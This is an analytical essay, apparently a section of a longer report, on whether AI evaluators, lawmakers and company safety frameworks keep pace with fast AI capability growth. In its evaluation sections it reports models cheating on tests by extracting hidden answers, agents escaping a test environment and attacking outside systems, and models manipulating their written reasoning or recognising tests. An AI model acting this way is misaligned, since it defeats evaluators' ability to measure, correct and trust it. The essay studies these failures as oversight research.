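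Average daily trading rose by half between the last quarter of 1970 and February 1971, faster than the growth that had overwhelmed brokers in 1967, but there was no new crisis. Few histories of Wall Street mention the episode, and a detailed account exists mainly because Congress was still investigating the earlier failure. The exchange also reported that the price-reporting system for its trading floor kept working through the record volumes of 1967 and 1968 because it had installed a faster ticker and new data-processing equipment beforehand.

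In each of these successes, as with the brokers who coped, someone had built spare capacity before the surge. That pattern would matter for AI oversight if it held generally, but a few examples from one industry cannot show that it does.

The bias may also work in the opposite direction. A bank failure or a pile of undelivered shares is hard to miss, but a regulator that has begun to approve everything may go unnoticed for years. Such permanent failures matter most for the persistence test and are the least likely to produce an official report. The absence of a clear historical case of rate-induced tipping in an overseer is therefore only weak evidence that it does not happen.

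Researchers could build a fairer sample by selecting cases for their growth, regardless of outcome. For example, they could list every US bank that doubled its assets within two years and record how many failed, how many open warnings each had, and how long supervisors took to act. They could then compare these banks with others that reached the same size slowly. Differences in management and business model would still affect the results, but the sample would include banks that grew quickly and survived.

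## Measured speeds of AI growth and of lawmaking

Wall Street's overseers could measure growth by counting shares. AI capability has no such natural unit, so researchers have devised several measures, which give different speeds.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests AI models on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals do the same tasks, and the time they need serves as the measure of difficulty. METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

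p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and β determines how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when t equals h, so h is its 50 per cent time horizon. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone. When AI models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

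Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's estimates for individual models. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4.9 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12.0 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached 17.4 hours in April. The horizon for Mythos Preview could be anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours, because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. With 80 per cent reliability, it could complete tasks of only 3.1 hours.

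Later models outgrew the tasks or exploited loopholes in them. METR (2026) calculated a time horizon of 11, 71 or more than 270 hours for one model, depending on how it counted attempts to cheat. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Designing such tests is a central part of oversight, so AI may speed up its own development before it speeds up evaluation.

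The horizon has grown faster than a steady exponential because its doubling time has fallen. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's estimate for models since 2023 is 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158. The horizon therefore grew about threefold a year at the historical rate and now grows about sevenfold.

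The change surprised specialists. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and gave a one in five chance that it would be below 15 hours. By March, she considered this forecast much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

The speed of AI capability growth is better established than the level of capability. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains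 untested.

A doubling of the time horizon also does not always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easy range during 2024. Each doubling since then has represented more progress, so the doubling time understates how much AI has accelerated.

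The data are not enough to tell whether growth moved once to a faster exponential or is still accelerating. In the lag model, if an institution adapts to each doubling, a single increase in speed raises its lag to a new level, where it stays. If growth keeps accelerating, the lag eventually exceeds any fixed tolerance unless the institution's adaptation accelerates too.

### Other measures of growth

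The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when it came out on 9 November 2026. The previous record was 169. The index has risen faster since late 2024, when companies introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Fable 5.2 scored above even this faster trend, though Bogaart and her colleagues caution that its score is a single data point.

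A high score does not guarantee good work in an ordinary job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. An institution that oversees AI in the workplace may therefore face slower change than the index suggests.

Growth in the inputs to AI varies just as much. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites estimates that training computation grows four- to fivefold a year while algorithms become three times as efficient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, gives the growth in the cost of training leading models. Bogaart and her colleagues measure the computing capacity that companies add each quarter.

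| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation, adjusted for better algorithms | 12 to 15 times | About 3 months |
| METR's 50 per cent horizon | About 7 times | About 4 months |
| Cost of training leading models | 3.5 times | About 7 months |
| New computing capacity | 2.5 times | About 9 months |

New computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown more slowly since, while the growth of both the horizon and the index has accelerated. A regulator that tracked only computer chips would have missed that acceleration.

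The interval between releases is a reasonable measure of an evaluator's workload, because each release can require new tests and documents. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR's records list seven numbered versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 between August 2025 and June 2026, or about one every eight weeks. The interval is harder to interpret as a measure of capability growth, because a new version may be a large advance or a small correction. GPT-5.4, for example, had a shorter estimated horizon than GPT-5.2.

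Figures on use measure deployment, the other kind of forcing. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and the number of users has since passed a billion. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 per cent. The number of users will eventually stop growing, but AI activity could continue to grow. Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026 that near-daily use had more than doubled. His upper estimate was that nearly 2 billion AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, could soon exist if they run on cheap models. The workload of an office that receives applications written by agents could therefore keep rising long after everyone who wants AI has it.

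### Research that AI speeds up

AI growth could accelerate further if AI does more of the research that improves AI. The leading companies disagree about how much of that research AI already does.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

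These figures do not measure how much faster research has become. If the tasks made up all of OpenAI's research, and AI completed 46 per cent of the work instantly, the researchers would finish about 1.85 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.46)). But researchers choose which tasks to hand over and must check the results, so the true effect could be much smaller. It could also be larger, because agents can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have time for.

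Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had measured progress directly and found no significant acceleration. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

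Both statements can be true. New ideas get harder to find, so progress might have slowed without AI's help, and AI could be contributing a lot even if the index is steady. Its contribution may also have grown between the two statements. But Kavukcuoglu gave no figure, and a company that sells AI has reason to emphasise what AI can do.

METR studied Anthropic with more access than outsiders usually have. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main finding was that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. This is the best outside estimate, but few people can check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)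 discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence allowed several interpretations. The comparison also relies partly on Epoch AI's index, so it does not independently confirm the acceleration in that index.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it might meet the threshold imminently. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

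### The EU AI Act from proposal to enforcement

Lawmaking is easier to time, because each step has a date. The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI and separate duties for general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The law has taken effect in stages:

| Date | Step | Years since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | 0 |
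| December 2022 | National governments agree their position | 1.6 |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position | 2.1 |
| December 2023 | Governments and Parliament reach a deal | 2.6 |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force | 3.3 |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses take effect | 3.8 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 4.3 |
| August 2026 | Most other provisions take effect, and the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models | 5.3 |
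| December 2027 | Duties begin for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring (originally August 2026) | 6.6 |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery (originally August 2027) | 7.3 |

The last two dates come from amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, as *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* notes.

The Commission's draft contained no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and the European Parliament added duties for such models to its text about six months later. Governments and Parliament agreed on the final rules a year after the launch. The formal steps before the law entered into force took another eight months, and the power to impose fines began two years after that. Lawmakers spent about 12 of the 44 months between the launch and the first possible fine noticing the problem and deciding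 what to do. More than half of the 44 months was a transition period that they chose, much like the one that delayed stricter supervision of Silicon Valley Bank.

The amendments suggest that the EU can revise a law much faster than it can write one. The Commission proposed the postponements in November 2025 and they became law the following year, whereas the original Act took more than three years. CFG had predicted that the Act would be difficult to amend. This revision was fast partly because it gave companies more time, and a proposal to add duties might have met far more resistance.

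### Slower and faster responses in the United States

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 federal documents on AI, including bills that had not passed. It gives three examples of enacted measures, which took 435, 445 and 664 days to go from proposal to law. For comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

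These examples are not an average, and none regulates advanced AI. The 435-day measure is part of a law against human trafficking, the 445-day one provides AI training for government purchasing staff, and the 664-day one suggests AI as a research topic for a fellowship in flood forecasting. Bills that never pass have no completion time, so figures for enacted laws make Congress look faster than it is. But the examples suggest that taking a year or more is normal for Congress even when rapid AI progress does not complicate the subject.

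A state can move faster. California's governor signed SB 53, a law on advanced AI, in September 2025, less than nine months after its introduction. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The legislature had passed an earlier and stricter bill in about seven months in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings. The extra year before California had a law was therefore due to a political decision.

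Agencies can act faster still when they already have the necessary powers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. It did not need a new law, because it can already investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. By mid-October it had issued subpoenas to both companies, according to CBS News, and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic had disclosed several incidents between July and September in which its models broke into outside computer systems during tests.

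Italy's data protection authority used existing powers even faster. It ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched and ten days after a data leak. OpenAI restored the service in Italy about a month later, after changing how it informed users about their data. The authority's investigation continued until December 2024.

An agency can therefore take its first action within weeks or months, but a final decision takes much longer. Existing powers also cover only some problems. The FTC, for example, can act if a company deceives customers about safety, but it has no general power to license AI models or forbid their development.

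### How to measure the lag

Comparisons of these cases are only fair if they measure the same interval. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* proposes start and end points for the three kinds of lag it distinguishes:

| Lag | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Deployment or its effects change | Reliable data show the change |
| Institutional | Someone verifies the signal | An institution makes a substantive response |
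| Distributive | Wages, hours or regional employment change measurably | Support reaches the affected workers or regions |

A response is substantive if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded programme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count.

Observational lag can be long even where governments collect a lot of data. If robots take over transport inside a warehouse while workers continue to pick and pack goods, employment statistics don't change, because the workers still have the same jobs. Counts of robots don't show which tasks the robots have taken over. The paper therefore also proposes tracking how often companies report and what share of deployments the reports cover, since a government could respond promptly to everything it sees and still miss most of what happens.

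Hung and colleagues provide similar evidence about laws and policies. Only 9 of their 684 documents mention the risks that arise when many AI systems interact, and only one of the nine describes governance measures in detail. Experts in a separate survey rated finance as extremely vulnerable to 17 of 24 AI risks, but for each broad group of risks, fewer than 30 per cent of the documents covering it mention finance. General financial laws, which the study mostly leaves out, may cover some of these gaps. Still, the speed of lawmaking is a poor measure of oversight if the laws do not address the relevant risks.

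Under the proposed definition of institutional lag, the FTC's subpoenas end the lag because they open a formal review, even if the review leads to nothing. The EU's postponement would also end the lag because it changes an enforceable obligation, even though the change leaves people unprotected for longer. Researchers would do better to record separately when an institution notices a problem, decides on a response, enforces it and next revises it, and whether the response reduces the harm.

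The time between revisions of a rule is the best guide to 1/α, the response time in the lag model. The AI Act took three years to go from proposal to law, but that is only one observation, and it measures how long it takes to write a new law. An institution with broad rules might adapt much faster than that by updating its technical guidance every few months, while one that passes a law and never revisits it adapts more slowly. Measuring α would require several revisions by the same institution, and few AI rules are old enough to have been revised that often.

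### Where the delay comes from

A report by Bengio and colleagues gives the most official account of why policymakers find AI difficult to govern. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on it but did not endorse any particular policy. The report sorts the difficulties into four groups: gaps in scientific understanding, information that only developers have, market failures, and the design and coordination of institutions. The last group includes the mismatch between monthly AI progress and laws that take years. Slower AI growth would give scientists more time to close the gaps in understanding, but would not by itself make companies share information or reward them for safety.

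The METR study of Anthropic illustrates the information problem. Anthropic withheld some evidence from the public because the evidence could help competitors. METR had already seen it and written its analysis, so speed did not prevent the public from learning more. Faster competition may make companies more secretive, but they would still have much of the same motive in a slower race.

The speed of AI progress complicated the AI Act. ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were already negotiating, and they had to add new rules. With slower progress, they might have finished the original law before general-purpose models became important. Political resistance also complicated the negotiations. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, after European AI companies, including France's Mistral, had lobbied against strict regulation. Governments and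 Parliament still reached a deal the following month.

AI's speed is harder to blame for the postponement of the duties for high-risk uses. The Commission argued that companies could not prepare properly because the technical standards were late. In an open letter in July 2025, more than 40 European companies had also asked for a two-year pause. Many of the postponed duties concern record-keeping, data quality and human supervision, and do not need rewriting with every new model. Slower AI growth would have made the delay less harmful, but the standards might well have been late anyway.

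Political choice has also removed existing rules in the United States. In October 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's launch, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump opposed the order and revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, so the requirement lasted less than 15 months.

Fast AI growth and slow institutions can also be joint causes. In the lag model, doubling the speed of growth adds as much to the long-run lag as halving the adaptation rate. If Congress takes 664 days to pass a law, AI's speed explains why the time horizon could double about five times before the law takes effect, but not why passing it takes that long. Lobbying adds to the delay.

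The dates show a long lag but do not establish tipping, because nobody has measured how much lag a legislature or an AI regulator can tolerate. Enforcement dates also do not show whether an institution can still detect and correct dangerous AI. The evidence is mixed on whether responses are getting slower. The EU postponed major duties, but California passed a law soon after a veto and the FTC acted within months.

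It would be more worrying if each missed deadline led experts to resign and companies to stop preparing, which made the next deadline harder to meet. The institution would then adapt more slowly as it fell further behind, as in the network model by Vasconcelos and colleagues. The EU's new deadlines allow a partial test. If the duties begin in December 2027 and the authorities enforce them, the postponement was only a delay. Another postponement would be consistent with a loss of function, though it could equally reflect a political decision to regulate less.

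### The case for waiting

A lag may also be deliberate. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that the best response to a widening gap between technology and law is often to wait. He compares a regulator to a company that can postpone an investment until it knows more. A rule passed today may address the wrong problem, and passing it gives up the chance to choose a better rule later. Any estimate of the value of acting now has to count that loss.

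For example, suppose a technology is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and a rule would bring a net benefit of 100 if the technology is harmful and a net loss of 60 if it is not. If lawmakers cannot repeal the rule, acting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20 on average. If they wait a year, they learn whether the technology is harmful and pass the rule only if it is. If a harmful technology does 30 units of damage in that year, waiting is worth 0.5 × (100 − 30) = 35 on average, so waiting is better.

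Faster growth can reverse the result. If the technology spreads fast enough to do 80 units of damage during the year, waiting is worth only 10. Waiting and acting are equally good when the damage is 60. Faster deployment may also reveal problems sooner and shorten the wait, so the outcome depends on whether knowledge or damage accumulates faster.

The argument also depends on how hard the rule is to undo. If the rule expires after a year unless lawmakers renew it, the harm from a mistaken rule might be only 10 instead of 60. Acting now is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45, which is more than waiting is worth in both cases. Rinehart's reasoning therefore supports temporary rules at least as well as it supports having none. CFG wants governments to act faster but partly shares his concern, conceding that the AI Act may be premature and could commit the EU to the wrong approach.

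Rinehart adds that waiting would not leave AI unregulated, because the US government already has more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents, along with consumer protection and product recall powers. The FTC's investigation supports this claim, but the number of documents is weaker evidence, because Hung and colleagues found that most documents that mention a risk cover it in a few sentences at most.

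The value of waiting disappears if harm becomes irreversible or if the regulator loses the ability to act later. A company that postpones an investment can usually still make it next year, but a regulator that waits may lose its ability to act as its experts leave and the industry builds itself around unregulated products. To remain able to act, it has to keep collecting data, retain staff who understand current AI, and decide in advance what evidence would make it act.

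## What has happened to AI evaluators and company safety rules

Evaluators produce much of the evidence that a regulator that is waiting to act would need. They are also more vulnerable than legislators to fast capability growth, because a single new model can make their tests useless.

### What an evaluation involves

Evaluators start writing tasks for a model long before they receive it. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, they need some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, because only the failures show the upper limit of its ability.

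Once METR has a model, staff connect it to software that lets it use tools and work in many steps. They try several versions on a small practice set, since a model can perform far below its ability with the wrong software. In November 2025, METR measured a time horizon of 2.7 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Preliminary tests with OpenAI's own Codex software, on slightly different tasks, suggested a time horizon of less than an hour.

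The model then attempts every task six times. According to METR, these runs should take about a day, but faulty tasks and software failures often force staff to start again. Several people check suspicious successes for cheating before anyone calculates a result. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, not counting the time to write the tasks.

Evaluators still have to decide what the result means. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months and considered whether that would be dangerous. It relied partly on assurances it had not verified, such as that OpenAI had not trained the model to hide its reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal staff then had to approve the report.

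In METR's worst case, OpenAI's models would reach a time horizon of 13.4 hours by April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached an estimated 17.4 hours. The forecast may have been right about OpenAI, but a regulator that had used it as a limit for the whole industry would probably have been wrong within five months.

### How long outside testers have had

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but only days with some models in 2025, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the claim to a Financial Times report based on accounts from eight people familiar with the matter. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

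METR's experience partly supports the report. It received only an earlier version of GPT-4.5, a week before the model's release in February 2025. In April it evaluated OpenAI's o3 "in a relatively short time" with simple software, and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. But it had about four weeks with GPT-5 that summer. Testing time therefore fell sharply between 2023 and early 2025 but did not keep shrinking. There is too little evidence from 2026 to show a trend, and METR did not say in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol how long it had to test the model.

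Press reports blamed the shorter tests on competition. Faster AI progress can add to that pressure because rivals improve more while a company waits. At the current doubling time of 129 days, rivals' time horizons grow 2.7-fold during a six-month test, compared with 1.8-fold at the historical 210 days. A company that can run a long test without falling too far behind in a slow race may not be able to do so in a fast one, although it still chooses its own release dates.

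Governments have begun to ask for testing time themselves. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks companies to voluntarily give US agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft said 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. Thirty days is enough to run existing tests but probably not to write new ones, and a company could offer less. The order covers only models above a secret threshold for cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets this threshold and decides which models meet it. The White House finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

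The UK government's AI Security Institute has usually tested leading models before their release. It reportedly did not receive Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna before their launch on 22 September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to let US agencies test the models first. METR, in partnership with Anthropic, published an evaluation of Opus 5.5 on launch day. Outside testing was therefore possible at that pace, and the British institute lacked early access for political reasons.

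### How quickly tests reach their ceiling

A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it, because it can then no longer show how capable they are. METR's main set of tasks has the best-documented history. METR (2026) describes how it enlarged the set that January, and its later notices record what happened next:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | METR publishes its method; the set soon has 170 tasks, 14 of which take people eight hours or more |
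| November 2025 | METR judges that the set is not saturated and can measure horizons of roughly 10 hours |
| 29 January 2026 | METR enlarges the set to 228 tasks, 31 of them long |
| 20 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 scores so well that its horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours |
| 8 May 2026 | METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable |
| November 2026 | METR publishes results from longer, more open-ended tasks |

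The enlarged task set lasted 99 days before METR's warning, and a model had strained its ability to measure after 22 days. METR took about ten months to move from its original tasks to the enlarged set, and nearly another ten months to publish results from longer tasks. For about six months of 2026, its main test could not reliably measure the best models. The time between versions is only a rough guide to how long a replacement takes to build, because METR has few staff and many other projects. The tasks it added in January also came from an existing collection, and had passed quality checks too late for the first version.

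Slower growth would have helped. Suppose a new set of tasks can measure horizons up to four times that of the best current model, so it lasts for two doublings. If horizons double every 129 days, the set lasts eight and a half months, but a replacement takes ten. If they double every 210 days, the set lasts almost fourteen months and the replacement is ready in time, even though the models reach the same level in both cases.

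However, tests for more capable models also take longer to build. A task that takes a person a month takes at least a month to time. Hiring more people lets METR time more tasks at once but does not shorten any of them. If evaluators keep timing people and the horizon doubles every four months, timing a four-month task takes as long as a full doubling. Slower growth postpones this problem but does not remove it. Evaluators can estimate the times instead, as METR had done for 26 of its 31 long tasks in January, but estimates make the results less accurate.

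Other tests have become outdated just as quickly. *Think Fast*, which measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning, used data up to April 2026 to predict that models could handle seven-minute tasks this way by 2028 and 30-minute tasks by the end of the decade. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could probably handle tasks of 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, and had nearly saturated the tests. METR and Epoch AI built MirrorCode, in which models recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. Models seem to have solved part of it before the researchers finished building it, and they can now complete tasks in it that would take people weeks.

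Cheating can also make a test uninformative, which is why METR had three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and its estimate ranged from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, but it had to rely on the long-term trend and on test scores OpenAI supplied.

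METR has changed its methods in response. For a report on risks at several companies in early 2026, it combined six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges such as hacking METR's own systems, and information on how companies use AI agents internally (METR, 2026). It lists nine reports on individual models for 2025 but only two for 2026 up to September. METR says it lacks the capacity to measure every notable model, which partly explains the drop. But it also moved staff time into assessing whole companies, so it isn't necessarily overseeing less.

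Developers save time by comparing each new model with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low risk from misaligned behaviour. Relying on this comparison is reasonable if the earlier judgement was right, but any error in that judgement carries over to every later model that Anthropic compares with Fable 5.

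### How companies changed their own rules

The leading companies have written safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. Several changed in 2025 and 2026:

| Date | Company | Earlier rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Release a model only if its risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Release a model with "high" capability if safeguards reduce the risk enough |
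| May 2025 | Anthropic | Protect certain models against theft by most insiders | Exclude sophisticated insiders from this requirement |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Review safety before public release | Also review safety before large-scale internal use in AI research |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Pause training if the required safeguards are not ready | Delay only if Anthropic leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe; publish regular risk reports |

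OpenAI's revision had several causes. The company said it had simplified the risk levels because of what it had learned, and that more automated tests would help it keep up with more frequent model updates. A new clause, written in response to competition, allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for dropping a commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models without listing this among the changes.

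Anthropic narrowed its security rule about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the rule to. Critics said this weakened the rule just before it would have taken effect. The timing suggests that the model was ready before the protections were, which would make speed part of the cause, but Anthropic did not give that explanation.

Anthropic blamed both speed and competition for the larger change in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense when AI was advancing rapidly and competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also cited slow government action and the difficulty of proving whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Chris Painter of METR replied that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could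 grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

Kaplan's argument does not show that speed alone defeated the old rule. A company that stops while others continue falls behind even when progress is slow, though it takes longer. If all companies had faced the same binding rule, Anthropic could have kept its commitment without falling behind. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now wants governments and outside auditors to enforce such frameworks.

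Google DeepMind's change, in contrast, made its rules stricter. OpenAI has shown that a company can learn from an incident within weeks. After a group of its agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its instructions when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked something outside the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. A test modelled on a known incident may still miss new kinds of misbehaviour.

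Models can reach the top of a company's risk scale, just as they can reach the top score on a test. OpenAI's framework has two risk levels, "high" and "critical". In June 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 as high on cyber capabilities. Little more than two months later, it rated GPT-6 Astra as critical and released it. Early signs of Astra's abilities did lead OpenAI to tighten its internal security, but the scale has no level above critical for a more dangerous model.

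These frameworks could have a second stable state, which rate-induced tipping requires. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that when one company weakens its standards, competitors have a commercial reason to follow. If all of them did so, none could easily restore strict rules alone, even after growth had slowed. Rapid growth might push companies into this state by making each delay more damaging to them, but strong rivalry could do the same even if growth were slower. Companies' revisions so far have made some rules weaker and others stricter.

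### Models that outsiders never see

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to keep their most capable systems internal for longer, possibly for as long as the systems are in use. A model that automates AI research helps its owner build the next one, and keeping it secret denies rivals the same advantage.

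Outside evaluators who first receive a model shortly before its release may therefore test one that the company has already replaced internally. Suppose a company starts using one model in January and a better one in March, then releases the January model in April. The evaluators test the January model while the company is already using the better one for its research. If the company never releases the better model, they may never test it.

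When METR forecast the abilities of OpenAI's models, it allowed for unreleased models by assuming that OpenAI might have had a similar model internally 60 days before the release. In 60 days, the time horizon grows by about 38 per cent at the current doubling time, compared with about 22 per cent at the historical rate. Slower growth would make the released model a better guide to the internal one. Each internal model would also stay in use for longer, which would give evaluators more time to arrange access.

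But however fast capabilities grow, companies could give evaluators access as soon as staff begin to use a model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes regular assessments of internal development. Laws could also require this access. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed laws and found that in most of them, "deploy" could be read to include internal use. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send summaries to the state. The US testing scheme is weaker on internal use. The order lets agencies assess models still under development, but according to IAPP, the 30 days of access count back from a planned release, so a model that is never released might never trigger them.

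### Capability level as a rival explanation

Evaluators might be struggling because AI has become too capable for them, in which case they would have the same trouble if it had improved more slowly. Pachocki describes one such problem. Companies check for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The newest models can manipulate this text, and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. Slower growth would leave more time to invent another method but would not make the old one work again. Models that recognise when they are being tested may also make evaluation harder, however fast capabilities grow.

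Rost examined the level-based explanation by comparing oversight arrangements for AI systems of different capability. He rated each arrangement on six requirements: whether it can justify its decisions to the public, hold developers to account, correct or stop a system, let affected people contest decisions, leave decisions to the lowest workable level of government, and withstand shocks. Arrangements for more capable AI were generally strained or failing on more requirements, but the increase was uneven. The count was three for sentencing software in US courts, one for the FDA's regulation of medical devices, three for the EU AI Act, four for the UK's AI Security Institute and six for companies' voluntary commitments.

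The pattern depends heavily on the voluntary commitments. Rost warns that it may also be explained by the fact that the most capable systems happen to have the weakest institutions. Companies' commitments are voluntary because companies designed them that way, and the AI Security Institute cannot stop a release because Parliament has never given it that power. The FDA, which has had legal powers and experience for decades, had the best result even though some of the more than 1,250 AI devices it oversees are far more sophisticated than sentencing software. Ordering the cases by the institution's age would fit the ratings about as well. Rost also devised the framework and did all the ratings himself, and he offers the results only as hypotheses.

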